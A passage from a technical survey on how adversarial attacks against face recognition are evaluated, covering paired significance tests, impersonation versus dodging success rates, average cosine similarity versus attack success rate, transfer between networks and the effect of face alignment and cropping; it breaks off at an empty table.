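These intervals assume independent pairs, but pairs that share a person are not independent. A rough correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs that share a target and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With Ahmadieh and Karimian's 200 pairs per target, even a correlation of 0.05 would make 1,000 pairs equivalent to about 91 independent ones and the interval more than three times as wide. Bootstrapping over people, as described for thresholds, can also account for this dependence.

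Evaluators usually run competing attacks on the same photographs, and comparing the two intervals wastes that information. McNemar's test uses it by looking only at the photographs on which the attacks disagree. Suppose two attacks are each run on 200 photographs:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 90 | 10 |
| A fails | 26 | 74 |

Attack A succeeds on 50% of the photographs and B on 58%. If the two were equally good, the 36 disagreements should split like 36 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 10 would then have a probability of about 1.1%, so B is probably better. Treating the two results as separate samples of 200 would give a probability of about 11%, which most researchers would consider inconclusive.

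The same test can compare attacked photographs with clean ones. In the ten-photograph example, the attack turned four matches with the owner into non-matches and no non-matches into matches. Four fair coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time, so a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 50% is not statistically significant with so few photographs. For the 50 people in the radio interference study, the FNMR would have to rise for at least 33 and fall for the rest for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

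McNemar's test needs the outcome for each photograph, but papers normally publish only totals. Totals of 50% and 58% could come from 16 disagreements, all in favour of B, or from well over 100 that split almost evenly. Publishing the individual scores would let readers run the test themselves.

### Why one photograph can match two people

In ordinary image classification, a model chooses one label per image, so a picture of a cat that it labels a dog is no longer labeled a cat. A face verification system compares a photograph with each reference separately, so it can accept the same photograph as a match for two different people.

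At a cosine threshold of 0.30, an embedding matches any reference within 72.5 degrees of it. Two strangers' references are typically about 90 degrees apart, so one embedding can match both. An embedding halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. In principle, one embedding could match eleven people whose references are all at right angles to each other, with a cosine of 1/√11, or 0.3015, with each.

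This overlap affects attacks that move a photograph straight towards a target. Suppose the photograph has a cosine of 0.6 with its owner's enrolled photograph and 0 with the target's, and the two references are at right angles. After a shift of φ degrees towards the target, the cosine with the target is sin φ and the cosine with the owner is 0.6 cos φ. The photograph starts to match the target at 17.5 degrees but still matches its owner until 60 degrees, when its cosine with the target is 0.87.

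An attacker who aims at both goals can do much better. In this example, a shift of about 25 degrees in the best direction is enough both to match the target and to stop matching the owner. Impersonation alone needs 17.5 degrees and dodging alone 19.4, so doing both is only slightly harder if the attacker knows the model.

Some evaluators define success in a way that rules out double matches. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), on attacks against near-infrared cameras, counts impersonation as successful when the target is the system's top choice and dodging as successful when the true person is not. Since there is only one top choice, every successful impersonation is also a successful dodge.

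### Impersonation without dodging

In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how often real attacks end up between the two thresholds. They altered photographs to impersonate a target, then checked whether the same photographs still matched the attacker. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 10 out of 255, ran the optimisation for up to 200 steps, and set each network's threshold for an FMR of 0.1% on all of LFW.

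In one experiment, they computed the perturbations on MobileFace with DI, an attack that randomly transforms the image at each step to improve transfer. On networks the attack had not used, impersonation succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. The same images dodged recognition as follows:

| Evaluated network | Dodging ASR |
|---|---|
| MobileFace (surrogate) | 99.2% |
| FaceNet | 18.2% |
| IR152 | 2.2% |

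The geometry above gives a plausible explanation. On MobileFace, the long optimisation pushes the embedding out of the attacker's region. On another network, the same perturbation shifts the embedding less, perhaps enough to reach the target's region but not to leave the attacker's. Zhou and colleagues give a similar account, in which the altered image lies near the target's decision boundary but has not crossed the attacker's.

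Impersonation did not guarantee dodging, even on the surrogate. BSR, a different attack, dodged only 52.4% of the time on LFW when IR152 was both the surrogate and the evaluated network.

The dodging rates may be somewhat too low because Zhou and colleagues compare the altered photograph with its own original, as many privacy papers do. At a threshold of 0.30, the photograph's embedding would then have to shift by more than 72.5 degrees, compared with 60 in the example with a separate enrolled photograph.

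Their own method optimises a weighted sum of the impersonation and dodging objectives, removes the smallest pixel changes, and uses the freed pixels for changes that favour dodging. The dodging success rate rose to 32.5% on FaceNet and 5.4% on IR152, while the impersonation rate stayed about the same at 26.3%. The relative improvement in dodging was considerable, but on IR152 about 95% of the altered photographs still matched the attacker.

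### Privacy tools scored on impersonation

A criminal who impersonates someone may also want to avoid being recognised, but for many purposes a double match is good enough. For a person who alters a photograph to stay anonymous, it is a failure. Many evaluations of privacy tools nevertheless measure only how often the photograph matches a chosen other person. Ahmadieh and Karimian, for example, present their attack as a response to privacy concerns, but their 85.9% is an impersonation rate. Their method includes a term that pushes the photograph away from its owner, but they report how removing it affects impersonation (a fall from 91.0% to 84.6% in one test), not dodging.

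Kwon and Zhang argue that privacy tools should be judged on dodging. If a stalker compares a photograph with one known picture of the victim, it makes no difference whether the photograph also matches the target person. They also object that a user could frame an innocent person with an impersonation tool, since the user chooses whom the photograph will resemble.

Their results support the first argument only in part. Two tools designed for impersonation, TIP-IM and DiffAM, had dodging rates of 49.63% and 48.75%, well above the 12.38% baseline. Impersonation tools can give some protection, but their impersonation rates don't measure how much. MASQUE, which Kwon and Zhang designed for dodging, reached 84.92% using a second photograph of the user. Comparing dodging rates favours MASQUE, but that doesn't explain the poor result for the impersonation version of CLIP2Protect.

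The habit has persisted. *Phantom* (2026), which is about protecting photographs from face-swapping, observes that most make-up methods are still optimised for impersonation.

### Counting both outcomes together

The simplest remedy is to record both results for each photograph. At a threshold of 0.30, the ten photographs divide as follows:

| Outcome | Photographs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the target only | 2, 4 | 2 |
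| Matches both people | 1, 7, 10 | 3 |
| Matches the owner only | 3, 5 | 2 |
| Matches neither | 6, 9 | 2 |
| No face found | 8 | 1 |

The attack succeeds at impersonation for 50% of the photographs and at dodging for 50%, but it achieves both for only two photographs in ten. Three of the five successful impersonations still match their owners.

If the impersonation and dodging rates come from the same images, the share of images that achieve both goals can't exceed the smaller rate. Zhou and colleagues' images dodged FaceNet and IR152 10.2% of the time on average. If the 25.6% impersonation rate is an average over the same two networks, at least 60% of the successful impersonations still matched the attacker.

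No such limit applies when the rates come from different images. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) lists rates for both dodging and impersonation, but treats them as separate attacks. With perturbations computed on MobileFace, one standard method succeeded against ResNet50 in 31.27% of dodging attempts and 42.57% of impersonation attempts. These figures don't show how often one image would do both.

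Some attackers want a double match, in which the altered photograph matches both the target and the source, the person whose photograph was altered. Huang et al. (2025), in *AdvFaceGAN*, consider an employee who uploads an altered photograph to a workplace attendance system under their own name. The photograph has to match the employee's existing photographs to be accepted, and it has to match an outsider so that the outsider can get in. Huang et al. therefore report both ASR1, the share of altered photographs that match the target, and ASR2, the share that match both the target and the source.

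Subtracting ASR2 from ASR1 gives the share of adversarial images that match the target but not the source, which is the success rate for an attacker who wants to both impersonate and dodge. The table gives this rate for MI-FGSM, one of the older attacks that Huang et al. tested for comparison, on 110 LFW photographs (10 sources and 100 targets).

| Evaluated network | Attacker's knowledge | Matches target (ASR1) | Matches both (ASR2) | Matches target only |
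|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | white-box | 100% | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| FaceNet | white-box | 100% | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| ResNet50 | white-box | 100% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| MobileFace | black-box | 97.6% | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| SphereFace | black-box | 86.0% | 84.5% | 1.5% |
| CosFace | black-box | 80.2% | 78.9% | 1.3% |

This independently supports Zhou and colleagues' finding more strongly than their own figures do. On the black-box networks, nearly every successful impersonation still matched the source. The ten source photographs came from ten different people, so the source reference was presumably the unaltered photograph itself, which again makes dodging look harder than it would be in practice.

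TIP-IM shows the opposite extreme on white-box ArcFace, with an ASR1 of 100% and an ASR2 of 0%. Its black-box results are unclear because the paper's tables contradict each other. On MobileFace, one pair of tables gives TIP-IM an ASR1 of 89.1% and an ASR2 of 83.1%. A later table gives the same figures to AdvFaces, another attack, and lists TIP-IM at 95.6% and 21.5%. The two attacks' labels seem to have been swapped, so TIP-IM's share that matches the target only is either 6% or 74%, depending on which table is right.

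AdvFaceGAN adds a training term that keeps the altered photograph close to its source. In one comparison on FaceNet, adding the term lowered average similarity to the target by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale and raised similarity to the source by 9.1 points. ASR1 fell from 79.2% to 75.5%, while ASR2 rose from 30.4% to 42.3%. An evaluator who reported only ASR1 would have concluded that the term weakened the attack.

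In research on face morphing, which blends photographs of two people so that both can use one passport, a standard measure of attack success is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR). It counts a morph as successful only if it matches every person who contributed to it. *Ghost Attack* (2026) reports MMPMR following the international standard ISO/IEC 20059. It also reports an evasion success rate, which counts an image only if it escapes the system's fake-face detector and the recognition model accepts it.

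Other joint criteria concern the image's appearance. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* counts a generated face as successful only if it matches the target person and a separate classifier finds that it has an attribute the attacker chose. Any such criterion makes the ASR lower than the impersonation rate alone, so a comparison with papers that report only the impersonation rate requires recomputing one of the two rates.

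## Comparing attacks by average similarity or by success rate

Papers usually summarize an attack's scores with either the attack success rate (ASR) or the average cosine similarity between the attacked photographs and a reference. The two measures can rank attacks differently. Suppose two impersonation attacks, A and B, each alter the same five photographs.

| Attack | Similarity to the target | Average | ASR at a threshold of 0.20 | ASR at 0.30 | ASR at 0.40 |
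|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.27, 0.22, 0.21 | 0.48 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 0.38, 0.35, 0.34, 0.33, 0.10 | 0.30 | 80% | 80% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.30, A has the higher average similarity, but B succeeds twice as often. Two photographs account for most of A's average, and their high scores add no extra successes because a score of 0.90 counts as one match, just as 0.31 does. B's four matches are all within 0.08 of the threshold, which its success rate does not show. A system with a threshold of 0.40 would reject all four.

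### How the two numbers are related

A score of 0.48 passes every threshold from 0 to 0.48 and none above, which is 48% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. If no score is negative, the average similarity therefore equals the ASR averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. So average similarity and ASR at a single threshold can rank two attacks differently only if the attacks' order by ASR changes with the threshold, as it does for A and B. Average similarity also gives a threshold of 0.95, which no operator would choose, as much weight as 0.30.

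Song and colleagues reported three figures for an attack on ArcFace. At their threshold of 0.45, 97.5% of the altered photographs matched the target person. The average similarity was 0.532, and the ASR averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1 was 53.74%. The last two figures are the same measurement, although the paper lists them as separate criteria. They differ by about half a percentage point because the threshold was moved in steps of 0.01.

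They also tested the altered photographs on three networks that the attack had not used. Averaged over thresholds, the attack success rate was 17.7% on a ResNet, 12.3% on SphereFace and 9.1% on MobileFaceNet. The average rise in similarity to the target followed the opposite order, at 0.082, 0.110 and 0.297 respectively. The threshold-averaged rate reflects the final similarity scores, so subtracting the rise from it gives starting similarities of about 0.09, 0.01 and −0.21. Strangers' scores average close to zero, so −0.21 is implausible, and at least one of the MobileFaceNet figures is probably wrong.

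An average very close to 1 does guarantee a high success rate. Each photograph that fails at a threshold τ falls short of 1 by more than 1 − τ, so if the average is m, the share that fails can't exceed (1 − m)/(1 − τ). Kim and colleagues list three earlier attacks by average cosine only, with values of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.52, an average of 0.98 means that at least 95% of the photographs pass, and an average of 0.90 means at least 79%. The bound gives no information when the average is below the threshold.

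### The scores behind an average of 0.33

As part of a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues reran an earlier attack that rebuilds enrolled faces from similarity scores. The rebuilt faces had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to the enrolled ones, and about 0.2% passed at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. The attack sends 100 face images to a system, uses the returned scores to estimate the enrolled embedding, and has a network generate a face to fit the estimate. Errors arise because the attacker's surrogate model differs from the system's, because 100 scores cannot fully determine an embedding of 512 numbers, and because the generated face does not match the estimate exactly.

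The team removed these errors one after another. Giving the attacker the system's own model raised the average cosine to 0.46, and skipping the drawing step raised it to 0.53. Choosing the 100 images to capture as much as possible of the variation between faces raised it to 0.64. Overall, the average roughly doubled from 0.33, but the success rate rose from almost zero to over 97% because the threshold lies between the two averages.

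Without the drawing step there is no image to submit, so the 0.64 figure doesn't come from a usable attack. The two results being compared also come from different networks, with thresholds of 0.5195 and 0.5422.

Most of the information missing from the average is in the spread of the scores. The paper's supplement gives the ASR of the original attack at three thresholds on the network where the average was 0.33. The last column of the table shows the ASR predicted by a normal distribution with that average and a standard deviation of 0.07.

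| FMR | Threshold | Measured ASR | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.246 | 88.9% | 88% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.301 | 64.0% | 65% |
| 1 in a million | 0.520 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The same average cosine can therefore occur with a success rate of 89% or of less than 1%. A reader given both the average and the standard deviation could have estimated all three rates.

The last threshold is somewhat suspect. Each tenfold tightening of the FMR from 1% to one in 100,000 raises the threshold by about 0.054, but the next, to one in a million, raises it by 0.22. Kim and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly drawing 4,096 people from a web-collected dataset. Each draw gives about 8.4 million impostor pairs, so only the eight or so highest-scoring pairs determine the threshold, and a few people listed under two names could produce the jump. Kim and colleagues argue that their thresholds are,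 if anything, too strict, which fits this explanation. Had the threshold kept rising at the earlier pace, it would be about 0.355, and about 35% of the rebuilt faces would pass instead of 0.2%, though their average cosine would still be 0.33.

### A patch that moves the average by 30 points

Averages are even harder to interpret across networks. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, trained a network to generate a patch that makes a face resemble a chosen target. Re-identification means recognising the same person across different cameras. The team reports average cosine similarities as percentages:

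| | To the person shown | To the target | Between random pairs | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, no patch | 75% | 18% | 20% | |
| FaceNet, with patch | 69% | 48% | 22% | 27% |
| ResNet50, no patch | 85% | 66% | 68% | |
| ResNet50, with patch | 76% | 77% | 66% | 54% |

On FaceNet, similarity to the target rose by 30 points, but 27% of attempts succeeded. Similarity to the person shown fell by 6 points, so patched photographs were still, on average, more similar to that person than to the target. On ResNet50, similarity to the target rose by only 11 points, but attempts succeeded twice as often.

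The final averages of 48% and 77% rank the networks in the same order as the ASR, but this agreement means little because the two networks score strangers differently. Two random people score 68% on ResNet50, so 77% is only slightly above the level of strangers, while 48% on FaceNet is far above it. Claudel and colleagues don't report the success threshold, which makes the results hard to reconcile. If the scores are spread evenly around their averages, the threshold must be well above 0.48 on FaceNet and slightly below 0.77 on ResNet50. Alternatively, the patch may work very well on about a quarter of the faces and poorly on the rest. A histogram of the scores would show which explanation is right.

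### Deriving the paired cosine shift

Success rates are also a weak measure of how much a change in test conditions matters. Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same protected photographs under two front ends, one that shrinks the whole photograph and one that aligns and crops the face. Dodging succeeded less often on aligned faces, mostly because the two front ends resample the image differently. But the size of the drop in success rate also depends on how many photographs happen to score near the threshold.

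Their alternative is the paired cosine shift. Let cos_W be the cosine between a protected photograph and its unaltered version under the whole-photograph front end, and let τ_W be the threshold there. Let cos_A and τ_A be the same quantities for aligned faces. The derivation has four steps:

1. The margin of a dodging attempt is τ − cos, which is positive when the attempt succeeds.
2. Moving from whole photographs to aligned faces changes the margin by (τ_A − cos_A) − (τ_W − cos_W), which equals (τ_A − τ_W) − (cos_A − cos_W).
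3. An unaltered photograph has a cosine of 1 with itself under both front ends, so its margin changes by τ_A − τ_W. This part comes from the thresholds alone.
4. Subtracting it from the change in step 2 leaves cos_W − cos_A.

Both thresholds cancel out. A negative shift means the protected photograph looks more like its owner when the test uses aligned faces instead of whole photographs, so the whole-photograph test overstated the protection.

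The calibrated thresholds for IRSE50 were 0.311 on whole photographs and 0.271 on aligned faces. Suppose three protected photographs have the following cosines:

| Photograph | Whole | Aligned | Dodges when whole | Dodges when aligned | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | yes | yes | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | yes | no | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.53 | no | no | −0.08 |

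Photograph 2 has a margin of 0.061 when whole and −0.059 when aligned, a change of −0.120. The thresholds account for −0.040 of this, which leaves −0.080. All three photographs lose the same amount of protection, but only photograph 2 contributes to the difference in success rates.

### Why the gap in success rates shrinks at both ends

Nearly every photograph ends up like photograph 3 under a weak attack and like photograph 1 under a strong one. Parlayıcı and colleagues showed this by running MI-FGSM with six perturbation budgets on 300 photographs for each of four evaluated networks. The table gives the average results, with the budget in steps out of 255.

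| Budget | Dodging ASR, whole | Dodging ASR, aligned | Gap (points) | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 0.5% | −2.7 | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | 14.2% | −11.0 | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 37.4% | −22.2 | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | 64.4% | −20.1 | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | 82.5% | −10.7 | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 91.1% | −5.2 | −0.028 |

The largest gap in success rates is 8.2 times the smallest, while the largest cosine shift is only 1.34 times the smallest. Dividing the gap by the original success rate increases the variation. The attack loses 82% of its successes at a budget of 8 but 5% at a budget of 32, so the choice of budget could make the same attack look fragile or robust.

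The cosine shift is less sensitive to the budget but still depends on it. With no perturbation, both cosines are 1 and the shift is zero. With a very strong perturbation, both cosines approach the value typical of two different people, and the shift shrinks again. The decline from 0.037 to 0.028 at the larger budgets may be the start of this shrinkage. The ratio of 1.34 therefore describes budgets from 8 to 32 steps and may not hold outside that range.

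### What the cosine shift leaves out

Cancelling the thresholds helps isolate how the front end affects the attacked photograph, but the threshold also affects the person who posted it. Across the four networks, the threshold for aligned faces is on average 0.043 lower than for whole photographs, which makes dodging harder.

Parlayıcı and colleagues' results for DI-FGSM, a variant of MI-FGSM that randomly rescales the image while computing the perturbation, show how the two measures can differ. At a budget of 16 steps, its cosine shift was practically zero (+0.006), but its success rate was 10.8 points lower on aligned faces. The lower threshold probably explains most of this loss. On CelebA-HQ, the team's own attack, which concentrates the perturbation on the face, lost 0.061 of its margin. The cosine shift accounted for only 0.018 of that loss, and the thresholds accounted for the other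 70%. The team therefore says the cosine shift is not an operational privacy metric and reports success rates alongside it.

The cancellation in step 3 also relies on comparing each photograph with its own unaltered version. If the reference is a different photograph of the same person, the unaltered photograph has its own cosine under each front end, c_W and c_A. Subtracting the unaltered photograph's change in margin then gives (cos_W − cos_A) − (c_W − c_A). The thresholds still cancel, but the evaluator also has to measure the unaltered photographs. For example, if a protected photograph scores 0.25 whole and 0.33 aligned, and its unaltered version scores 0.60 and 0.68, the corrected shift is zero because alignment raised both scores by 0.08.

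Some evaluations report averages against both kinds of reference. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) gives the average cosine to the same image, the average cosine to nine other photographs of the person, and the ASR at an FMR of 5%. Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated their margin test with other photographs of 142 people. On IR152, their own attack lost 0.146 of its margin against the same photograph, 0.111 against the average of the others and 0.118 against the closest match among them. The loss therefore does not come only from comparing a photograph with itself.

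### MobileFace and the missing common unit

MobileFace behaves differently from the other three networks. For the team's own attack on FFHQ portraits, the cosine shift was −0.099 on IR152, −0.060 on IRSE50 and −0.030 on FaceNet, but +0.136 on MobileFace. The average is −0.013 over all four networks and −0.063 without MobileFace. On the make-up photographs of LADN, including MobileFace changes the sign of the average, from −0.011 for three networks to +0.053 for four. An average over networks can therefore be close to zero even when a front end matters a lot on each of them.

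This may be because MobileFace's scores for strangers change more between front ends. Their average falls at least 4.4 times as much from whole photographs to aligned faces as it does on any of the other three networks. An attack that makes a photograph look like a stranger's can therefore push the cosine lower on aligned faces.

If this is right, standardising each score against the scores of strangers should reduce the discrepancy. The evaluator subtracts the average impostor cosine and divides by the standard deviation of the impostor cosines, using the same network and front end. For attacks computed without taking alignment into account, this removed 51% of MobileFace's deviation from the other networks. That is as much as one could expect, since standardising removed only about 49% in a simulation where the change in the average caused the whole deviation. For attacks that took alignment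 into account, it removed only 15%, and the team has no explanation for the rest. The test planned in advance pooled the two groups and gave 33%, and the team separated them only later.

Standardising also gives different networks a rough common unit. The standard deviation of impostor cosines on aligned faces is 0.071 for IR152 and 0.161 for FaceNet, so a cosine shift of 0.05 is about 0.7 standard deviations on IR152 and 0.3 on FaceNet. Averaging raw cosines over the two networks treats the two shifts as equal.

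The size of a standard deviation depends on how the system compares photographs. With several photographs of each person, MI-FGSM lost 3.29 standard deviations on IR152 when the system used the closest match and 6.45 when it used the average. Averaging narrows the spread of impostor scores, so the same loss equals more standard deviations. For the team's own attack on MobileFace, using the closest match, the change in margin was indistinguishable from zero in cosine units but was a gain of 1.34 standard deviations after standardising. The team draws no conclusion about whether the margin rose or fell.

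### Showing all the scores

Evaluators can avoid choosing between an average and a single success rate by plotting the ASR against the threshold. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which studies attacks on AI models that describe images, does this for 19 models. In its main results, a similarity above 0.5 counts as a success, and an appendix varies the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The average similarity does not depend on the threshold.

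For face recognition, the FMR is a better horizontal axis than the cosine because it means the same thing on every network. *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019) tests images meant to match two people at once and reports success at five false match rates. These are its results for two of the attacks, labelled GS and IS, on one network:

| FMR | GS | IS | Lead of IS (points) |
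|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 4.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 18.9% | 18.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.8% | 44.0% | 40.2 |
| 1% | 29.5% | 74.1% | 44.6 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 93.7% | 12.2 |

IS is better at every FMR, by 5 to 45 points, and its lead is largest at an FMR of 1%. The lead shrinks at the lowest and highest FMRs, much as the gap between front ends shrank at both ends of the budget sweep, but here only the threshold changes and the images stay the same. The paper also plots the full distribution of distances next to that of an ideal attack, which shows how much room for improvement remains.

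A plot of margins is useful when the threshold is fixed but may later change. In the example at the start of this section, attack B's successes at a threshold of 0.30 have margins of 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, and attack A's have margins of 0.60 and 0.50. Raising the threshold by 0.05 would remove none of A's successes and two or three of B's, depending on how the system treats a score exactly at the threshold.

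Histograms can also include ordinary genuine and impostor pairs, as Kim and colleagues' do. Their improved attack, which also passes a strict setting on Amazon's service, succeeded 50.3% of the time against one network on AgeDB, at the threshold for an FMR of one in a million. Only 32.0% of genuine pairs passed the same threshold. The rebuilt faces imitate the enrolled photograph itself, while AgeDB's genuine pairs show the same person at different ages.

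## Testing on other models and with realistic image preparation

An outside attacker rarely knows which network a bank or search engine runs, or how its software crops and resizes photographs. A perturbation made on a surrogate model therefore has to work on a network someone else trained and survive unfamiliar image preparation. Success on the surrogate model is weak evidence that it will do either.

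### Why a shift on one network is weak evidence about another

Separately trained networks do not share a coordinate system. Rotating all of a network's embeddings together would leave every cosine similarity unchanged, so training does not determine which direction on the sphere corresponds to which face. Two networks can therefore produce the same match decisions and still place the same photograph at unrelated points. When an attack made on one network is tested on another, only the altered pixels carry over, and the second network maps them to its own embedding shift.

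Suppose a perturbation lowers a genuine pair's cosine on the surrogate from 0.60 to 0.05, below the surrogate's threshold of 0.30. On the evaluated model, the clean pair scores 0.55, the threshold is 0.25, and the same perturbation rotates the embedding by only 15 degrees. The angle to the reference then grows from 56.6 degrees to at most 71.6. The threshold angle is 75.5 degrees, so the pair still matches whichever direction the embedding moves.

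Score scales also differ between models, as RobFR's thresholds showed. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) set distance thresholds for six networks at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a thousand. A pair of faces matched on AdaFace if their distance was below 0.80, but on MagFace only if it was below 0.31.

Different networks also rely on different parts of the face. When Yang and colleagues mapped the regions that most affected each network's output, the maps for the same photograph differed between networks. A perturbation concentrated where the surrogate is sensitive may therefore miss the regions the evaluated model uses. Yang and colleagues improved transfer by covering small random patches around the eyes, nose and mouth at each step of the attack, which kept it from depending on one region.

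### Transfer in the benchmarks

In 2020, Yang and colleagues used each of RobFR's 15 models as the surrogate and tested the resulting images on the others, allowing pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255. Perturbations transferred well within a family of architectures, and also among AM-IR, CosFace-IR and ArcFace, which have similar training losses. Light networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy to fool with images made for other models. Perturbations computed on FaceNet transferred worst, and no other model shared its architecture or its training loss. The team aligned and cropped every face before the attack, so the results show how well perturbations transfer between networks, but not whether they still work when a full photograph is aligned and cropped afterward.

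Later work has found the same dependence on the surrogate. For example, Zhou and colleagues' impersonation images seldom dodged networks other than the surrogate.

Rosberg and colleagues studied software that anonymises photographs by replacing each face with an invented one. Their test system uses an ArcFace network to represent identity, so a perturbation that misleads ArcFace can make the invented face resemble the real person. They computed perturbations on seven networks, including ArcFace itself and a ResNet50 trained on ordinary images, then used six recognition networks to check whether the output still matched the original person. The table shows the average match rate across the six.

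| Network used for the attack | FMR of 1 in 1,000 | FMR of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (the system's own) | 20.1% | 7.3% |
| ElasticFace | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| CosFace | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| AdaFace | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| MagFace | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| ResNet50, ordinary images | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| FaceNet | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| No attack | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The attacker was more than twice as successful with the system's own network as with the best substitute. The choice of scoring network mattered even more. With ArcFace as the surrogate and an FMR of one in 10,000, ElasticFace matched 23.0% of the output faces to their owners, while FaceNet matched 0.5%.

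Rosberg and colleagues conclude that even the ordinary ResNet50 can expose identities, because MagFace matched 2.98% of its output faces at an FMR of one in 10,000. This is weak evidence, since MagFace matched between 2.4% and 3.2% for every surrogate, and the paper gives conflicting MagFace baselines without an attack, 0.16% for the original system and 3.74% for both versions with a retrained ArcFace. If the true baseline is near the higher figure, the attack added nothing. The team also chose the attack strengths by eye and averaged over fog, snow and other distortions as well as noise, so these rates are not comparable with tests at a fixed perturbation budget.

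Zhang and Sun's benchmark, RobFace, is a fixed collection of altered faces. It relies on transfer, so an evaluator can run the faces through a new system without computing an attack on it. To build the part with adversarial glasses, they altered 6,000 pairs of photographs step by step against one recognition system and kept about 600,000 intermediate versions. A search program then chose 2,334 of these, aiming for a set on which the scores of five other systems followed their scores under a strong white-box attack as closely as possible.

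Across the nine systems tested, RobFace's scores had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.99 with the white-box scores, depending on the kind of alteration, and testing took less than 1/200 as long as white-box testing. But the nine include the systems used to choose the images. Zhang and Sun count only three as unseen, and a high correlation over three points can easily arise by chance. A high correlation also shows only that the scores rise and fall together, not that they match. For changes of lighting, RobFace ranked the systems correctly, but its scores visibly differed from the white-box scores. A suite of this kind can help a buyer choose between systems, but it does not measure how often a determined attacker would succeed.

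### Two ways to prepare a photograph

Rosberg and colleagues found that blurring images slightly before passing them to the ArcFace network, combined with retraining the network on attacked images, nearly eliminated the leak at a false match rate of one in 100,000. Blurring removes fine detail, as does shrinking a photograph, which recognition systems do before passing the face to the network.

Some evaluators resize the whole photograph to the network's input size, while deployed systems align and crop the face first. If the photograph is 256 pixels wide and the network's input is 112, each pixel of the resized image spans about 2.3 original pixels. The aligned crop covers a region about 199 pixels wide, so each of its pixels spans about 1.8 original pixels and the face is 1.28 times larger in the input. The alignment template also sets the distance between the eyes at about 35 pixels, while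 after whole-image resizing it depends on how the photographer framed the face.

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how the thirteen privacy methods in their survey prepare images, reading the released code or, where there was none, the paper. Seven methods resize the whole image, four crop the face detector's bounding box without aligning it, and one does not document its procedure. Only TIP-IM, from 2021, detects and aligns the face. One method's code crops the face when testing impersonation but resizes the whole photograph when testing dodging. CLIP2Protect computes its published score on a cropped image but saves the uncropped one as the protected photograph.

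### The same files, scored twice

To measure the effect, the team scored the same altered image files with both front ends, setting a separate threshold for each at an FMR of 1%. MI-FGSM, the standard transfer attack, used a budget of 16 steps across the whole photograph. The other attack uses up to 26 steps on some pixels and concentrates most of the change on the face, so the two attacks' success rates are not directly comparable.

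| Evaluated networks | Attack | Dodging, whole photograph | Dodging, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard | MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Four standard | Budget-allocating | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Three newer | MI-FGSM | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Three newer | Budget-allocating | 75.5% | 35.1% |

On the standard networks, MI-FGSM lost 56% of its successes and the budget-allocating attack lost 7%. On the three newer networks, which neither attack had used as a surrogate, they lost 95% and 54%. The supplement's separate results for the newer networks average 2.4% for MI-FGSM and 39.8% for the budget-allocating attack on aligned faces, probably because the software there located the landmarks on the altered photographs, as a deployed system would, rather than on the clean ones.

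MI-FGSM's 56% loss is probably too high as a general figure, since the attack lost 37% at 16 steps in the budget sweep described earlier. The difference seems to come from how the team used FaceNet as a surrogate. For the main set, the team gave FaceNet pixel values scaled for a different kind of network. When it regenerated the attack with each surrogate's proper scaling, the loss was 36%.

To check whether its own alignment code had affected the results, the team scored one set of files with eight front ends, including the complete detector, aligner and network of InsightFace, a widely used face recognition library. On a newer ResNet-50, MI-FGSM succeeded 41.3% of the time on whole photographs and between 3.0% and 6.3% of the time with every front end that located the face first. Output sizes of 112, 128 and 160 pixels made almost no difference. On a newer MobileFaceNet, the bounding-box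 crop was the hardest front end to dodge. Dodging succeeded 10.0% of the time on these crops, compared with at least 20.0% on aligned faces and 74.7% on whole photographs. The bounding-box crop had also given the highest FMR with a borrowed threshold.

### Which step causes the loss

The two front ends differ in several ways at once. To separate them, the team introduced the parts of the aligned front end one at a time and recorded how much each changed the dodging rate:

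1. Crop: restrict the attack to the area that the aligned crop covers, about 61% of the photograph.
2. Resampling: enlarge the face to the size it has in the aligned crop.
3. Rotation: turn the face upright.
4. Landmark shift: find the landmarks on the altered photograph, where the perturbation has moved them by about 2.6 pixels.

The changes are in percentage points, from 300 photographs per evaluated network:

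| Attack | Crop | Resampling | Rotation | Landmark shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
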